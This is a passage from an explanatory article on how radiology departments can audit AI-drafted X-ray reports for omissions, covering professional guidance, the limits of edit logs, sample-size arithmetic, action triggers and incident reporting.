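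Clinical audit starts from a written standard, such as "every pneumothorax visible on the X-ray is in the report". The department measures its practice against the standard, makes changes and measures again. This method suits AI drafts because it can use a random sample. A 2013 European Union directive on radiation safety (2013/59/Euratom) requires member states to ensure that clinical audits take place. The directive applies to X-rays and CT but not to MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation.

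### What professional bodies ask for AI tools

The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the American College of Radiology approved at its 2026 annual meeting, says that practices should monitor the performance of their AI models and use their existing peer-review or peer-learning programmes to discuss complications that AI may have contributed to. For generative models that the FDA does not regulate, it recommends additional oversight, which may include review by an ethics board. Its recommendations are not binding, and it does not explain how to count omissions.

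The parameter also suggests that practices may track how often radiologists override or modify AI output, to find users who need training and models that perform poorly. For drafts, this rate is ambiguous, because a radiologist who changes almost nothing may be getting good drafts or checking them too little.

Facilities that follow the AI practice parameter can earn the ARCH-AI quality designation, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*. Practices can monitor their AI tools after deployment through Assess-AI, a national registry run by the American College of Radiology.

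In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists gives British departments more detailed instructions. Departments should keep an inventory of AI devices with version numbers and name a person responsible for monitoring. They should regularly audit AI output, ideally against pathology or the patient's outcome, and otherwise against the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. They should also look for types of abnormality that the AI consistently misses, and discuss AI errors at REALM.

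The guidance covers imaging devices that are directly involved in diagnosis but excludes large language model tools. A vision-language model that drafts reports from X-rays could count as either. Applying the guidance to it anyway would be sensible, since the risk to the patient is the same.

The European Society of Radiology helped draft a multi-society statement on buying, implementing and monitoring AI tools. Imaging Technology News (2024) summarised it in January, more than two years before South Korea approved AIRead-CXR. Speakers at a dedicated session of the 2026 European Congress of Radiology discussed how to keep algorithms reliable after deployment, according to DI Europe's *AI after deployment*.

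The example audit in the British guidance needs changing before departments use it for drafts. It is designed for software that detects pneumothorax, and it counts a case as a true negative if the AI and the radiologist's report agree that there is no pneumothorax. Experts look at the image only when the two disagree, so the audit does not detect a pneumothorax that both omit. Such shared omissions are more likely when the radiologist starts from the AI's draft than when she reaches her own conclusion first.

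The same example suggests a partial remedy. A department can begin in shadow mode, running the AI but hiding its results from clinicians. For a drafting tool, this is the only period when all the signed reports are independent of the drafts. After launch, the department can preserve some of that independence by withholding drafts from radiologists for a small random share of studies. The model still writes a draft of each for the audit, but the radiologist reports without seeing it.

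### Why edit logs mislead

The easiest way to audit drafts is to compare each one with the report the radiologist signed. Dreyer proposed in *Narrow vs Generative AI* that a second AI model make this comparison and compile the results for each hospital, each product and a national registry. Nobody has to reread any images, but the comparison can only detect errors that radiologists corrected.

Suppose a month's drafts contain 120 omissions and 120 misstatements, and that radiologists correct 50 percent of the omissions and 80 percent of the misstatements. (These figures are invented.)

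| | In the drafts | In the edit log | Left in the signed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Misstatements | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| Omissions as a share of errors | 50% | 38% | 71% |

Most of the errors that reach clinicians are omissions, but misstatements look like the larger problem in the log. A developer who set priorities from the log would probably make the mistake of working on misstatements first.

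Trends in the log can be just as misleading. If radiologists become less careful and start correcting only 40 percent of omissions and 70 percent of misstatements, the log shrinks from 156 entries to 132. The drafts appear to have improved by 15 percent, but errors in signed reports have risen from 84 to 108.

Something like this may have happened in the KARA-CXR study, in which radiologists approved more drafts unchanged over time. The researchers wrote that this did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, according to Radiology Business. They also called for studies in clinical practice of whether long exposure to drafts changes what radiologists will accept.

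Many edits do not correct errors. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which uses a language model to sort clinicians' edits to AI-drafted discharge summaries, tells the model that an edit may introduce a new error, add unsupported information or be purely stylistic. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, the Northwestern Medicine study, the median amount of editing equaled 31 percent of the draft's words for chest X-rays and 63 percent for other X-rays. Much of this editing was presumably stylistic, so the amount of editing has the same weakness as a measure as the word-overlap metrics.

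*RADAR* (2026), a benchmark built from preliminary and final CT reports, shows how to learn more from edits. A language model listed the discrepancies between the two versions, and an attending radiologist rejected the incorrect ones and added those the model missed. A radiologist then labelled each proposed edit for whether she agreed with it, how serious it was given the indication, and what type it was. This process filters out trivial or wrong edits, but it can't recover an error that nobody corrected.

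### An audit protocol

To find those errors, someone has to read a sample of the images afresh. The following procedure combines the professional guidance with the methods from earlier sections:

1. Keep the untouched draft, the signed report, the edits and any later addendum, along with the model version and everything the model received as input.
2. Sample at random from all studies for which the software tried to write a draft, including drafts that radiologists signed unchanged.
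3. Have a radiologist read each sampled image without seeing the draft or the signed report, and list the findings that belong in a report. She should have the indication and any earlier images.
4. Compare her list with both texts, and code each error using the five questions. Code the draft and the signed report separately.
5. Run the tests of cause on a subset of the omissions.
6. Compare the results with triggers for action that the department has set in advance, discuss instructive cases at a learning meeting, and send the findings to the vendor and, where necessary, the regulator.

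Storing the drafts is the easiest part of an audit. Northwestern's system automatically logged all model output, the final report, the time taken and whether the radiologist used the draft. But the American College of Radiology advises against permanently storing AI output that the radiologist did not incorporate into the report. A department can probably respect the purpose of this advice by keeping drafts in a separate audit database with a fixed deletion date, so that no clinician comes across an unchecked draft in a patient's record.

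The sample should also include failed drafts, because leaving them out can make the error rate look too low. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* recommends that hospitals adopting these tools report failed generations alongside omissions, unsupported findings and corrections.

Coding the AI draft and the signed report separately shows what the radiologist contributed. If the draft omits a real nodule, she caught the omission only if the signed report includes it. If the draft includes a real nodule and the signed report does not, she removed a correct finding. In an edit log, that deletion would be easy to mistake for the correction of a fabricated finding.

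The person rereading the image can miss things too, so a second reader should settle disagreements without knowing which text came from the AI. With a second independent reading of part of the sample, auditors could also use capture–recapture to estimate how many omissions both readers missed.

Omissions of clearly visible findings are the most useful for testing why the model left something out. Hospital staff can usually run the tests that need only the model's answers, but they will normally need the vendor's help to use probes.

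### How many images to reread

An audit needs enough true cases of a finding, not just enough images. Suppose the drafts miss a share $p$ of pneumothoraces, by omitting or denying them. The probability that an audit of $n$ pneumothoraces finds no misses is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no misses among 300 pneumothoraces would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. A department whose audit finds no misses among 300 can therefore be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. In general, the upper limit with no misses among $n$ cases is about $3/n$. A single miss among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6 percent.

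If 2 percent of X-rays show a pneumothorax, auditors would have to reread about $300/0.02=15{,}000$ X-rays to find 300 cases. At one minute per X-ray, checking for this one finding would take 250 hours.

Current drafts would probably fail such a test long before the end. In the South Korean emergency department study, even AIRead, the best of the five models overall, missed two of nine pneumothoraces. An audit could more realistically aim to estimate a miss rate well above zero. If it finds 20 misses among 100 pneumothoraces, the 95 percent interval runs from about 13 to 29 percent. An audit would need about 5,000 X-rays to include that many pneumothoraces.

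Departments therefore need enriched samples, which contain more true cases than random samples do. They can find cases through signed reports that mention a pneumothorax, records of chest drain insertions, later CT scans, or X-rays flagged by another AI system. Signed reports are the riskiest to use alone because they exclude every pneumothorax that both the draft and the radiologist missed.

The remedy is to combine the enriched sample with a random sample of everything else. Suppose another AI system flags 400 of 10,000 X-rays. Radiologists would reread all 400 and a random 600 of the remaining 9,600, so each of the 600 would represent 16 X-rays.

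| | X-rays | Reread | Pneumothoraces found | Missed by the drafts | Estimated pneumothoraces | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 160 | 30 | 160 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 9,600 | 600 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 162 | 32 | 192 | 62 |

The drafts missed 19 percent of pneumothoraces among the flagged X-rays. The weighted estimate for all the X-rays is 62 of 192, or 32 percent. That difference comes from only two X-rays, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 53 percent. Enriching the sample with flagged X-rays reduces the rereading, but the random part of the sample still has to be large enough to give a useful estimate.

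Sampling for misstatements takes much less work. To find out how many reported pneumothoraces are false, the department can search the drafts for the word and check those images. It needs 300 drafts that assert a pneumothorax rather than 15,000 X-rays.

Radiology Partners, a large American practice, already uses a version of this design. It uses language models to extract findings from radiologists' reports and compare them with the output of image-reading AI, according to Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at the group's technology division, told Hall (2026) in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* that radiologists can then review a sample of the cases and extrapolate to the rest. Her sample includes cases where the AI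 and the report agree as well as those where they differ. This matters for omissions, because any that the radiologist missed will be among the cases that agree.

### When to act on the results

In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement between the AI and radiologists on pneumothorax cases rises from 3 to 8 percent over two audit cycles. This could trigger a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring of all pneumothorax detections until the department understands the cause. The same rise could easily be chance in samples of 100 cases (3 to 8 disagreements), but almost certainly is not in samples of 500 (15 to 40).

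With drafts, a fall in disagreement also deserves attention. A department might start with triggers like these and set the thresholds according to its own workload and the danger of each finding:

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| A dangerous finding is missing from a signed report | Compare the report with the untouched draft and file an incident report |
| The miss rate for a finding exceeds the agreed limit | Warn radiologists and consider suspending drafts for that type of examination |
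| Radiologists sign many more drafts unchanged | Reread a larger sample of the unchanged drafts |
| Drafts mention a finding much less often than before | Look for changes in patients, scanners, software or data connections |
| The model, a scanner or the image-processing software is about to change | Repeat the shadow test |

The fourth trigger is a change in how often drafts mention a finding, which can be detected without rereading images. If 40 of 2,000 drafts mention a pneumothorax in a normal week and only 20 of 2,000 do the next week, the drop is unlikely to be chance. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) recommends monitoring inputs and outputs for such changes while the correct answers are unknown, then investigating whether the model or the data supply is at fault. This method will not flag a model that has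 missed small pneumothoraces since its first day, because the model's output is stable even though it is inaccurate.

Updates are a known danger. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the AI's recall rate to nearly half of all studies. Staff noticed, and recalibration solved the problem. If the upgrade had made the AI less sensitive instead, there would have been fewer alerts and probably fewer complaints. If a drafting model starts omitting findings after an update, the omissions could go unnoticed for the same reason.

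A list of coded errors with model versions and matching images is far more useful to a vendor than a complaint that the drafts have got worse. The Royal College also suggests asking suppliers how they investigate false negatives and whether they share incidents from other sites. An omission that occurs twice a year in one hospital may be a clear pattern across fifty. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after deployment.

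### Results from routine use

Few results have been published from drafting tools in routine use, and none include a separate omission rate for drafts written from images. The Northwestern study is the most detailed. Radiologists there reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had been written with drafts. They found no difference in how often omissions, extraneous content or errors of context appeared in reports written with and without drafts.

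With 400 reports in each group, however, the study could have missed a moderate increase in omissions. If 8 percent of the reports written without drafts had an omission, the study would have had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 14 percent, but would probably have missed a rise to 10 percent.

The study also counted addenda that corrected errors, which radiologists added to 16 of 11,980 reports written before the model was introduced and 17 of 11,980 written with it. This is weak evidence that quality stayed the same. At the day-to-day error rate that Brady cites, each group would contain roughly 360 to 600 errors, so addenda would have corrected fewer than one in twenty. Omissions could have increased substantially without changing the number of addenda.

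In a separate test in shadow mode, software searched the drafts of 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. There were 33 according to the final reports, and the software flagged 24 of them, or 73 percent (95 percent interval roughly 56 to 85). Radiologists had described eight of the nine it missed as small, suspected or uncertain, while the drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Most of these errors look more like false negations than omissions. At that rate, finding 300 such cases would take nearly 890,000 X-rays. The 33 also exclude any cases that the final reports missed.

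The test also showed how drafts can help. The system identified a large pneumothorax that a preliminary reading had missed. The emergency department had sent the patient home, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later, after an attending radiologist read the X-ray.

Earlier figures from Radiology Partners do separate types of error, but for AI impressions written from findings that a radiologist had already dictated. *Technological Innovation & Considerations for Post Market Performance Monitoring in Radiology* (Kottler, 2024) covers 3,000 randomly selected reports. A language model compared each AI impression with the final report, and a panel of radiologists reviewed the results. Clinically significant errors affected 4.8 percent of the AI impressions before radiologists edited them and 1.0 percent afterward. Missed findings accounted for 1.3 percentage points of the 4.8,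 and the rest were misstatements or faulty recommendations. One impression left out a markedly distended bladder that was in the findings.

Kottler does not explain how the panel detected errors that were the same in both versions, so the 1.0 percent figure may be too low. She is a part-owner of Radiology Partners, which has an indirect interest in Rad AI, a maker of impression-writing software.

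The group's newer figures cover drafts of whole reports but mostly concern speed. Kottler told Hall that, across eight million CT and X-ray reports, drafts improved efficiency by 20 percent for CT and about 31 percent for X-rays. She also cited an average 40 percent improvement in "enhanced detection", but Hall does not say what the percentage is a share of.

Such a figure can vary greatly with the denominator. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* reports an internal test in which the company's drafts contained 63 percent of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. If radiologists miss 10 of every 100 abnormalities, the drafts would add about 6 detections per 100, which is an enhanced detection rate of about 6 percent under the Royal College's method of dividing extra detections by all confirmed cases. Neither figure measures how many findings the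 drafts omit that the radiologist would have reported.

### What an incident report can record

British departments report AI incidents in their hospital's own reporting system, often Datix, and to the national regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. The Royal College of Radiologists defines an adverse incident as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected the treatment or diagnosis someone could receive. "Almost caused" could cover an omission that a radiologist corrected just in time, but few people are likely to file a report each time they fix a draft. In the United States, where drafting products are still investigational, serious events normally go to the study's sponsor and ethics board.

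An incident system can record an omission only after someone has noticed it. By then, the signed radiology report may be the only text left, and it looks the same whether the AI never mentioned a pneumothorax or the radiologist deleted it. A useful incident report should therefore include the AI's unedited draft, the model version, and how and when the finding was discovered. It should also record whether a radiologist who didn't know the outcome could see the finding on the original image. The person filing the incident report can list the cause as "unknown", since they will rarely be able to test it.

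Sometimes a missing AI alert causes harm even though the software has worked as designed. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College, a hospital uses AI to move urgent head CT scans to the top of the reading list, but the software is not approved for children. A radiographer notices bleeding in a child's brain and does not alert anyone because she assumes the software will flag it. The report is delayed by several hours. An incident form with a field only for "device malfunction" would have no obvious place to record this.

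A low number of reported incidents is little evidence that omissions are rare. Harrison.ai says its products have processed more than 16 million studies with no reported serious incidents. This would be reassuring about failures that staff notice quickly, such as software that stops working. But if a draft omits a small lung cancer and the radiologist signs it, the cancer may not be found until a scan a year later, and whoever reads that scan may not know that an AI system drafted the earlier report.
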